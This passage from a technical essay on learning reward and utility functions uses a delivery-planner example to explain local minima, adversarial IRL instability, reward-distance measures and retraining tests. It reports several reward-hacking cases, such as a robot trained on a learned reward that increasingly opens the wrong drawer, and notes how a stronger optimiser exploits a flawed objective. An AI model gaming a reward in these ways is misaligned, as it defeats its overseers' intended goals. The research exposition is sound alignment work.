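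The opposing position is that no fixed function was ever correct. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, operate at different levels and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function can calculate the overall value of an outcome. One of Shah's commenters made a more modest objection. He expected that people would always worry that their judgments were wrong by some standard they couldn't properly describe.

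The evolutionary argument seems to overstate the limits on what a function can represent, since a function of history can also depend on context. It is more convincing as a reason to doubt that people already have such a function for a learner to discover, and Carroll and colleagues' analysis supports that doubt. Even if the planner knows the residents' weight in every week and exactly how night runs change it, the initial and real-time objectives lead to opposite plans, and more records of behaviour won't show which objective is correct.

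If the company lets residents vote on the objective, the result may depend on whether it holds the vote before or after the first noisy week. Residents who are unused to night runs have reason to vote for the initial reward, and those who have adapted have reason to vote for the real-time one.

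## Local minima in learning and in optimising

Even if residents' values never changed and the data covered every plan, the planner could still go wrong because it searches in small steps. Most learning systems use gradient descent. The learner starts with a set of numbers and a loss, which measures how badly those numbers fit the data. It works out how a small change to each number would affect the loss, then moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it fastest. It stops when no small change lowers the loss, even if a larger change would. Training a policy often works the same way, except that it raises Û instead of lowering a loss, so it can also stop short of the best policy.

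### Two readings of the same choices

Suppose residents compare plans that deliver the same parcels but differ by one unit of noise, and choose the quieter plan 73 per cent of the time. In Bradley–Terry terms, they avoid noise with strength 1. The learner doesn't take it for granted that people choose what they want, so it fits two numbers. The utility of a unit of noise is w, which is negative if residents dislike it. The other number, β, describes how well choices track wishes. At β = 1 people make the usual random errors, at β = 0 they choose blindly, and below zero they tend to choose what they don't want. Only the product βw affects behaviour, and here it should be −1. The learner minimises

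L = (βw + 1)² + 0.05(β − 1)² + 0.05w².

The first term measures the misfit to residents' choices. The second keeps β near 1, which expresses the assumption that people mostly choose what they want, and the third discourages extreme weights. The loss has two minima:

| | Better minimum | Worse minimum |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.37 | −0.78 |
| w | −0.71 | 1.18 |
| Loss | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Predicted share choosing the quieter plan | 73% | 72% |

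In the model learned at the worse minimum, residents like noise but keep choosing against their own wishes. A planner that maximised this model's utility function would run the noisiest timetable it could find.

Suppose the learner starts at β = −0.5 and w = 0.5, where the loss is 0.69. To reach the better minimum, β has to pass through zero. At β = 0 the first term equals 1 whatever w is, and the second adds 0.05, so the loss on any path reaches at least 1.05. Descent in small steps never raises the loss, so it can't cross β = 0 and ends at the worse minimum. If the learner starts at β = 0.5 and w = −0.5, where the loss is 0.59, it ends at the better minimum for the same reason.

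Ten times as many answers from residents would multiply the first term by ten and raise the barrier to 10.05, but the gap between the two minima would stay at about 0.2. Held-out answers would hardly help a learner choose between the minima, since the two fits predict almost the same behaviour. Nearly all of the gap comes from the penalties, mainly the one on β. Without the term 0.05(β − 1)², reversing the signs of β and w would leave the loss unchanged, so a learner that found both minima could not use the loss to choose between them.

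### Learning biases and values together

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's goals and mistakes together on a larger scale. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small grid mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal, five had a systematic bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were versions of these that also made random errors. From 8,000 demonstrations, the learner inferred a reward function for each maze and a single "planner", a neural network that turns a maze and a reward function into behaviour. The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned.

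| How the learner treated the planner | Share of maximum true reward, average |
|---|---|
| Assumed that demonstrators are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed random errors only | 79.7% |
| Learned it first, from 7,000 mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from random weights | 2.6% |

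The version with the random start predicted the demonstrator's behaviour better, even though its account of the demonstrator's goals was worthless. This suggests that the failure comes from the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, although it looks like a bad local minimum. To test the predictions, the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards. With the optimal demonstrator, the version with the random start predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that began from an optimal planner. The gap was similar for most of the other demonstrators.

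The successful version depended on a local search, which began at "people plan well" and stayed near it by taking small steps. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that a starting point is an odd way to express an assumption, because its influence depends on the step size and the length of training. He suggested penalising the planner for moving away from optimality, as the second term of L does for β. Shah agreed that this seemed better and said he had used a starting point because it was the first approach he thought of.

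Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network as the planner reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, against about 87 per cent for the networks. The networks compare better across all twelve demonstrators, where the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9 per cent because it earned less than 9 per cent with two of those that made random errors. The demonstrators were all simulated, so these results don't show how well the method would handle real people's mistakes.

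The people who supply the data may also be stuck at a local optimum. Suppose the town's dispatcher has improved her timetable one van at a time for years and never found a better one that needs every van to change depots at once. A learner that assumes she found the best timetable will infer that she likes the old depots. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) tested this case in a navigation task. Some of the demonstrations were the best possible routes, and others came from improving a random route until no small change helped. A standard method that assumes every route is the best possible didn't reach the right policy from the second kind, but both variants of a method designed for locally optimal routes did.

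### Rewards that move during training

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward function and a policy against each other. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known version, AIRL. A discriminator looks at a state s and an action a and estimates the probability that the expert, not the policy, took that action. It has the form

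D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where f is the learned function and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking the action. The training alternates between two steps. It adjusts f so that D separates the expert's actions from the policy's, then adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. If all goes well, the policy ends up matching the expert, D is one half everywhere, and f contains what the policy was rewarded for.

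This process can fail without a local minimum in the strict sense, because it doesn't minimise a single loss. Updating the discriminator changes the reward that the policy is maximising, and updating the policy changes the data that the discriminator has to classify, so the pair can cycle or drift. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proved that an older relative of AIRL, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), doesn't converge to the expert's policy even with unlimited data and model capacity. GAIL adds an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to vary its actions. Once the policy matches the expert's, the discriminator's reward is the same for every action, so the bonus alone pushes the policy away again. Without the bonus, the expert's policy would be an equilibrium, but the learned policy would explore less and overfit more.

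Luo and colleagues added a correction to the training objective that cancels the push. They proved that the correction works near the expert's policy in a simplified one-step problem. In simulated robot tasks, it sped up training and reduced the oscillation. Their proof of failure applies to GAIL but doesn't carry over directly to AIRL, because AIRL's reward already contains an entropy term, −log π.

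AIRL also has practical problems. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, whereas AIRL's reward changes during training, and that the discriminator tends to memorise the expert's demonstrations. The remedies it describes are to rescale the rewards, to train the policy for several steps between discriminator updates, and to take the final reward function from an earlier stage of training, before the discriminator memorises the demonstrations. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tests the discriminator separately by freezing the policy and continuing to train only the discriminator. The discriminator's predictions were unstable and uneven even though the policy's behaviour no longer changed.

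The instability also appears in language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to learn what makes a written chain of reasoning good. It compares a sparse reward, given once at the end of an answer, with a dense one, given for every token, and uses plain imitation of the expert's answers as a baseline. On school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 per cent with the sparse reward, 70.1 per cent with imitation and 38.4 per cent with the dense reward. Another model did almost equally well with either kind of reward. In some runs, mostly with denser rewards, the learned reward rose but the share of correct answers did not. The researchers think scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes.

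The dense reward in the failed run could still be used to pick out some correct answers. Using it to choose one of 16 answers the model wrote to each problem raised accuracy from 38.4 to 55.7 per cent. The model was still producing many correct answers, but training on the reward had not made them common.

### Why large networks rarely get stuck, and what that leaves open

The example with β and w has only two parameters, while modern networks have billions and seldom get stuck at a high training loss. There is a theoretical explanation for networks with far more parameters than training examples. Such a network can change its output on any one example by moving its weights very slightly. If the weights stay close to their random starting values, the output is nearly a linear function of them, so a squared loss is roughly bowl-shaped, with no local minimum worse than the best one.

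The proofs apply only to sufficiently large networks. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reports that earlier guarantees often required the network's width to grow as a high power of the number of examples n, in one case n²⁴. For a hundred examples, that is 10⁴⁸ units per layer, ignoring constants. The paper's own condition is milder, and *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) lowers the requirement to realistic sizes, with the number of parameters growing only in proportion to n. Networks that met this last condition predicted new examples well on a natural data set but not on a random one, so reaching the lowest training loss does not guarantee good predictions.

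Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, extended this kind of proof to inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner has to fit a reward and solve for the policy that goes with it. For wide two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, their algorithm finds a globally optimal reward, meaning one that makes the expert's behaviour most probable. The number of steps it needs grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes up to 256 times as many steps. Another way to avoid bad local minima is to pose a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that most formulations of inverse reinforcement learning are not convex and that practitioners settle for a local optimum. It revives a convex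 version that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 and rewrites it for standard software.

All these results concern how well the learned function fits the data. In the example with β and w, even a perfect fit determines only the product βw and leaves the sign of w undetermined.

Machine learning researchers call a problem underspecified when training can end in many solutions that fit equally well but behave differently on new inputs. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) demonstrates this by running the same learning procedure from six random starts in a world with ten states and five actions. The learned rewards led to nearly the same policy as the expert's but did not match the true reward.

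Reward functions learned from human decisions can also differ between runs that predict those decisions almost equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fitted reward functions to the decisions of 52 people and repeated the fits with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's starting weights and other random choices. With the paper's main family of methods, the rate at which the model's top prediction matched the person's choice changed by no more than half a percentage point between seeds. But the reward functions from two of the seeds had a correlation of only about 0.80, so each accounts for roughly 64 per cent of the variation in the other. Part of the difference may be harmless, as it is with potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

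*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers a reward function from experts who look different distances into the future. A grid search confirmed that one of its algorithms reached the global optimum, which took fewer than 100 iterations. In a toy problem where the learner had the wrong discount factors, many reward functions still reproduced the experts' behaviour exactly, but about 40 per cent of them did badly on new tasks. A better search couldn't have helped, because these functions already fitted the experts' behaviour perfectly.

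### Where the search for a good policy stops

The optimiser has its own landscape, with Û as the height. Suppose Û is correct and three vans can each use the old depot or a new one. If all three stay, the plan scores 10. If all three move, it scores 14. If they split, drivers waste time meeting each other and the plan scores 6. The policy moves each van independently with probability p, so its average score is

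6 + 4(1 − p)³ + 8p³.

This falls from 10 at p = 0 to about 7.4 at p = 0.41, then rises towards 14. A planner that starts with p below 0.41 and follows the gradient will learn to leave every van where it is. The gradient is accurate, but it points away from the higher value because a slightly higher chance of moving mostly produces splits.

The trap depends on how the designers built the policy. If the planner instead had a single probability q of moving the whole fleet, the average score would be 10 + 4q, and every step would lead towards the better timetable. But this design soon becomes impractical, because twenty vans and three depots allow about 3.5 billion assignments and the planner can't keep a separate probability for each.

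Even without a trap, progress can be very slow. Suppose the planner chooses between two timetables, adjusts the log-odds of choosing the better one, and knows the gradient exactly. The slope is then

p(1 − p) × (the difference in score),

where p is now the probability of the better timetable. The slope is always positive, so the planner never gets permanently stuck. But at p = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.0001 it is 2,500 times smaller. Climbing from one in 10,000 to one half takes about 90 times as long as climbing from one in a hundred. Someone watching the training would see a plateau and could easily mistake it for the end.

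The known guarantees rely on similar conditions. Gradient ascent reaches the best policy if the policy has a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in every state, if the gradients are exact, and if training starts in every state some of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a related result for soft policy iteration, which sets each action's probability in proportion to the exponential of its long-run value. For a fixed reward, each round improves the policy, which quickly converges to the one with the highest long-run reward plus entropy bonus. They add that the exact values are typically unavailable, so a practical algorithm has to estimate them. Large neural policies strictly meet none of these conditions, since their actions share weights and their gradients come from samples.

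Exploration is the main obstacle in many problems where an optimiser learns by sampling. A planner, for example, learns about a timetable only by trying it, in the town or in a simulator. If a good result takes ten correct decisions in a row and the planner makes each with probability one half, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the probability is one in ten, it succeeds about once in ten billion, and until then its attempts all look equally bad. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of Go, where the goal of winning is clear but random play almost never beats a competent opponent. AlphaGo's developers therefore started its training from human games.

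Slow runs and stuck runs can be hard to tell apart. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) trained simulated robots to walk, using 100 random seeds for each task. Some of the poor runs reached high rewards when given more time. Others settled into odd gaits that partly worked but couldn't be improved by small changes. With only a few seeds, a researcher might have seen just one of these kinds of failure, or neither.

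A search can also end at many different solutions that look equally good. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) trained policies for treating sepsis, restarting the training several times. The policies had similar estimated values but differed considerably in how often they recommended drugs that raise blood pressure. The variation was greater when the reward covered long-term outcomes. None of the policies was an obviously bad optimum, and a doctor could not have used the estimates to choose between them.

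### Language models that lose their variety

Reinforcement learning makes a language model repeat what has worked, and the model's answers therefore tend to become more alike. Researchers call a severe loss of variety entropy collapse. It can stop the learning itself. Fanconi and colleagues train their models with group relative policy optimisation, a common method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The method scores each answer by

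A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. If the answers are all the same, their rewards are equal, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A model is least likely to learn solutions it rarely produces. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the group has 16 answers. If the model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of groups contain at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, fewer than 2 per cent do. Meanwhile, training on easier prompts may strengthen habits that make the rare solution even rarer. Fanconi and colleagues list mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing a few kinds of output, among the risks of their dense rewards.

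Researchers disagree about whether such training finds new solutions or only makes a model more reliable at producing those it could already find. The answer depends largely on how many attempts the comparison allows. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 95 per cent and zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5 to 47.5 per cent. With 500 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost always solves both at least once, while the trained model solves only the first.

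A language model also gives almost every text some tiny probability, so "new" can only mean too rare to turn up in practice. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts is new in that sense, and training that makes it common counts as discovery. The sparsely rewarded model that scored 85.8 per cent in Fanconi and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because a higher score on single attempts is compatible with either view. Reinforcement learning can go beyond its starting point in board games, where Sun and van der Schaar note that it has reached superhuman play and produced novel solutions. Each game gives a reliable result, and a program can play any number of them.

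### What being stuck costs

When Û is good, an optimiser stuck in a local minimum loses value. Keeping the three vans at the old depot leaves the town 4 points worse off than a better search would.

A bad Û reverses this. Take again the planner with Û = d − n, whose day plan scores 10 by both Û and U* and whose night runs each deliver 150 parcels. Suppose that opening the depot at night also takes staff away from the day shift and costs 200 parcels. With at least one night run,

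Û = 8 + 0.5n and U* = 8 − 0.5n.

A planner that adds one run at a time returns to the day plan when its score drops from 10 to 8.5. A planner that compares whole timetables selects ten night runs, which score 13 but reduce the town's true utility from 10 to 3. The first planner avoids this loss only because its search is too limited to find the higher-scoring timetable.

The company would have no warning. After years of satisfactory timetables, it might reasonably conclude that Û was sound, even though the function had been wrong all along. If someone then installed a better optimiser and changed nothing else, the error would take effect. A good record under a weak search is evidence only about the plans that search could reach. Unlike with the limits they deliberately place on optimisation, developers don't know where an accidental limit will fail.

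Getting stuck in a local minimum during learning offers no such protection. If the learner ends at w = 1.18, the planner optimises a goal with the wrong sign. Even a weak planner can then add noise one run at a time, because every added run raises the score.

### Restarts, exploration bonuses and populations

Running a search again from different starting points is the simplest remedy. If one start in ten leads to the best solution, 29 starts give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. For the loss with β and w, a few random starts would find both minima, and the learner could keep the one with the lower loss. This works only because the penalty on β gives the right answer a lower loss. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the version with the worthless rewards also predicted behaviour best, so a developer who ran both versions and kept the better predictor would have kept the wrong one.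 Restarts help when the learner's measure of success ranks the true function highest, and they are most useful as a check. If several runs return different functions that fit equally well, the developer knows that the data do not determine which function is right.

Restarting the optimiser makes its search stronger. Restarts suit the walking robots, because a stuck gait is clearly worse than a good one and trying another seed in a simulator harms nobody. But when the optimiser is maximising a learned Û, restarts also worsen the optimiser's curse.

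Exploration bonuses reward a system for trying unfamiliar things. Sun and van der Schaar describe such curiosity-driven methods as necessary in versions of Atari games where rewards are rare. The bonuses directly address plateaus, because a planner rewarded for novelty keeps trying timetables that its current score alone would not lead it to try. But Û is least reliable on unfamiliar plans. If a bonus leads the delivery planner to test thirty night runs in a simulator, the planner will find out how many parcels they deliver, but the simulator will score the noise with the same mistaken weight. Testing them in the town would wake the residents. The bonus is safer when residents are asked about unfamiliar plans before the planner acts on them.

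Human demonstrations can replace some of the exploration. The dispatcher's records would start the planner near timetables that work, as human games did for AlphaGo, and near plans like those Û has data on. But they would also start it near her local optimum. If she never moved the fleet, p begins close to zero in the three-van problem, and following the gradient returns the planner to the old depot.

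Population methods run many searches at once and let them influence each other. For the strategy game StarCraft, Sun and van der Schaar list league-based training, in which a system practises against a range of other versions of itself. Two players who train only against each other can settle into a style that beats only the current opponent, but such a style does poorly against a varied league. A population of delivery planners could include some that move the whole fleet, and the others could copy them once the 14 points appeared. The method takes many times as much computing, and the population loses its variety if every planner copies the leader too soon.

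The planners in a population that shares one Û differ only in how they search. If Û = d − n, one of them will eventually open the depot at night, and the rest will copy it because it scored 13.

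## How to tell the failures apart and how they combine

When residents complain that vans are running all night, the company can't work out the cause from the complaints alone. The planner may have begun using Û before the learner had enough answers about night runs. The planner may also have moved to a kind of timetable that nobody had compared with others, or the fitting procedure may have stopped at a poor minimum where Û rises with noise. A planner whose own search is stuck is more likely to cause late parcels than night noise, but so is a Û that gives parcels too little weight.

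The company can find out more by changing one thing at a time and asking residents whether the results have improved. If only one failure is present, it should expect roughly the following:

| Change | Û used too early | Distribution shift | Learner stuck | Optimiser stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Results improve | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Data from the new situations | Results improve | Results improve | Little change | Little change |
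| Restarting the learner from other values | Runs return different functions that fit about equally well | Runs agree on familiar plans and may disagree on new ones | Some runs fit better and give better results | Little change |
| A stronger optimiser | Results often get worse | Results get worse | Results get worse | Results improve |

Several of these predictions overlap. Data from new situations help in the first two columns, because any new answers add to the total. The company should therefore try more data of the same kind first, and suspect distribution shift if that changes nothing. Restarts can produce different functions in three of the columns, so the company has to compare how well they fit, though a better fit can still mislead, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiments. A stronger optimiser normally raises Û whatever the cause, so only the residents' verdict is informative.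 The company should get that verdict on simulated plans before running any.

If none of the four changes helps, the problem may be the model of how people choose or who was asked. For example, if the survey covers only residents who sleep through the night runs, every restart will produce the same wrong answer.

### Distances between reward functions

The usual test of a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe two ways this can mislead. If training fails, the policy may behave badly even though the reward function is good. A bad reward function can also produce good behaviour during the test. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learner ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable it goes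 to C, the user's last choice.

Their alternative is to compare the learned function directly with the true one. Simple subtraction won't do, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but no decisions. Their measure is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Tien and colleagues used on their robots' reward functions. It first removes potential shaping by converting each reward function R into

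C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the expectation is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the first term, it also subtracts Φ(s) from R(s, A, S′), which has a minus sign, so the two changes cancel. The other terms remove Φ(s′) and any constant in the same way. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted functions over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is

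D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for functions that agree up to scale to 1 for exact opposites.

In a single choice between timetables there is no shaping to remove, so the second step is enough. The distance then depends on which timetables the company uses to compare the two functions. With U* = d − 2n and Û = 0.5d, the functions are perfectly correlated and the distance is 0 if every timetable in the comparison has n = d/4. If d and n instead vary independently with equal variance, the correlation is 0.45 and the distance is 0.53.

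Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm from optimising Û, provided the coverage is adequate. Suppose no transition is ever more than K times as common under either function's best policy as in the coverage distribution. Following Û's best policy then loses at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

of true return, where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. With γ = 0.99, the constant in front is already 1,600K, so the limit means little unless D is tiny. There is no matching lower limit, so a large distance may be harmless in a particular environment.

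The researchers tested the measure in a maze where a simulated point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward except at a remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. The table shows the distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions. Returns are calculated with the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward had a return of −5.19.

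| Reward function | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, a mixture | Return of a new policy | Return of the policy trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | – |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −5.43 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −5.05 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | – |

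The policies trained alongside AIRL's rewards did well, but new policies trained on the same rewards did very badly. EPIC clearly flagged the problem in both cases. It detected Mirage only when the coverage came from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which gets round the wall and then strays. Random or expert behaviour alone rarely visits the remote spot.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC compares the loss with the wrong quantity. The rewards can be huge while all policies earn nearly the same total, and a loss that is small next to ‖R‖₂ may then be everything there was to gain. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), has three steps. One version begins by converting R into

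c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ now follows the environment's own transition probabilities and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy would earn from s. This removes shaping and also differences in how a function divides reward among an action's possible outcomes. The second step divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance d between the two results.

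Suppose Û rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Switching from π₁ to π₂ then costs at most

U · (best true return − worst true return) · d,

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. For some pair of policies the loss is also at least a fixed fraction of the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. Any other measure with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

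In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, the loss had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with the STARC distance built in the same way. Measuring STARC from samples is harder. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, for a function whose true distance was zero. The estimates still ranked all the test functions correctly, so they can help a developer choose between candidates, but they are too inaccurate to use in the formula for the maximum loss.

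STARC's use of the environment's transitions also has a drawback. Of the two functions from earlier, one subtracts 2 points for every night run and the other subtracts 4 points for a run that wakes the street. Their STARC distance is zero if the vans wake the street half the time, but they rank timetables differently if the vans wake it one time in ten. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment where the system will operate, which the company can do only if it already knows about the new vans. EPIC doesn't treat the two functions as equivalent.

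A learned reward function can also be unreliable on the inputs used to measure its distance from another reward function. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the first step of EPIC, one such distance measure, evaluates the learned function on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

The bigger obstacle is that both distances require the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends them for data sets that contain it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that developers without the true reward could build a careful stand-in and add the stand-in's possible error to the measured distance. Alternatively, developers could compare many learned functions and put more trust in the largest group that agrees. This agreement is weak evidence if all the functions were learned from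 the same residents.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

Training new policies on a learned reward function directly tests whether it contains the goal or only helped the policy it was trained with. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run forward. They first trained a reward function together with a policy, called the sampler. A program answered 2,000 comparisons of the sampler's behaviour, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model. They then froze the reward function, trained new policies on it from random starting values, and scored those policies by the true reward.

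The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each. The longer the sampler trained, the better it ran and the worse the new policies did. In the 8-million-step run they examined, nearly all the comparisons involved good running, whereas with 1 million steps the comparisons covered bad, middling and good behaviour. The researchers suspect that the reward function from the longer training had too little information about how to get from bad behaviour, where a new policy has to start, to good behaviour.

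In a second experiment, an agent in a 20-by-20 grid earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. Samplers seldom entered the outer room, and the learned reward functions gave some squares there a high reward for no reason. Some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward functions, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with or without averaging, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

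The two kinds of test can disagree. In a simpler grid, longer sampler training increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward but did not noticeably harm new policies trained on it. All these tasks had simple rewards and simulated answers, and McKinney and colleagues warn that their remedies may not carry over to larger systems. A retraining test also needs a control, because a new policy can fail through bad luck in its own training. Training a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, as Gleave and colleagues did in the maze, rules that out.

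*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects faulty reward functions with feedback, then repeats the retraining test on them. New policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They advise training new policies for the same number of steps. That is sensible for a fixed engineering task, but a utility function meant for an AI more capable than people must still work if the AI searches harder than its predecessor.

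### Newer tests of reward models

Developers of language models usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by whether they scored the one correct response above three incorrect ones. The benchmark scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling and were of some use in choosing a reward model for PPO training. But performance after training could drop considerably if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model, so the highest-scoring reward model is not always the best one to optimise.

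Other results are less favourable to benchmarks. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks produced a ranking of reward models that had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after PPO training. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

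*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead checks how closely a learned function's ranking of many varied trajectories matches the true ranking. The researchers chose this because training policies on their long tasks took too many resources. Such a check can miss an error at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example of 1,000 timetables, Û put the worst one first and ranked the rest correctly, so it got only 0.2 per cent of the pairs wrong.

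*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that two common checks missed. A robot had to open the middle drawer of several, and Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Robometer passed the first check by separating successes from failures well, and the second because training on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. But the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials after training on Robometer's scores.

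This happened because the reward model separated successes clearly from most failures, which achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as high as a success. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the robot starts with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures, which score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1 respectively. With β = 0.5, the shares become about 31, 23 and 46 per cent. Wrong drawers become more common even though successes score higher, because both score well above the other failures.

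Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can make before training. They score the starting policy's attempts and see whether any unwanted outcome scores above the attempts it could replace. On a second task, stacking cubes, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. The share of stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where they tried it. It works only for outcomes that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces sometimes, so it would not have caught a timetable that the delivery planner had never tried.

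### A weak search that hides an error

The planner with Û = d − n adds one run at a time and never gets past the day plan, so every timetable the company has run has n = 0. If the company asks residents 100 questions a week about these timetables, the answers never bear on the weight of noise. After three years it has about 15,600 answers and has predicted them very well, but the weight is still wrong.

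When a stronger optimiser then chooses the timetable with ten night runs, which scores 13 under Û but only 3 under U*, the company sees what looks like distribution shift and may blame the new optimiser. But the error has been in Û for three years, and nobody found it because the old optimiser was weak.

Asking residents one question, whether they preferred the day plan or this timetable, could have exposed the failure. Û predicts that fewer than 5 per cent would pick the day plan, but 99.9 per cent would have. One answer choosing the day plan favours U* over Û by 21 to 1, and two favour it by more than 400 to 1. The company could have collected these answers before the change by running the new optimiser in a simulator and showing residents the plans it ranked highest.

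The experiment with two rooms is the closest evidence for this sequence. The samplers stayed in the inner room, so their comparisons left the other room unexamined, and an exact calculation of the best policy then found the false rewards there. However, the samplers weren't stuck at a poor solution, because the inner room was the right place to be. A good policy can therefore leave an error undetected, just as a stuck one can, if it never goes where the error is.

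### Early choices that select the evidence

Acting early can also change which answers reach the learner. Suppose the company surveys its 1,000 customers each December. Half are near the depot and put a weight of 3.5 on each night run, and half are far away and put a weight of 0.5 on it, so the average weight is 2. In January the planner has answers only about parcels, so it uses Û = d and picks the night plan (8, 4) over the day plan (5, 0).

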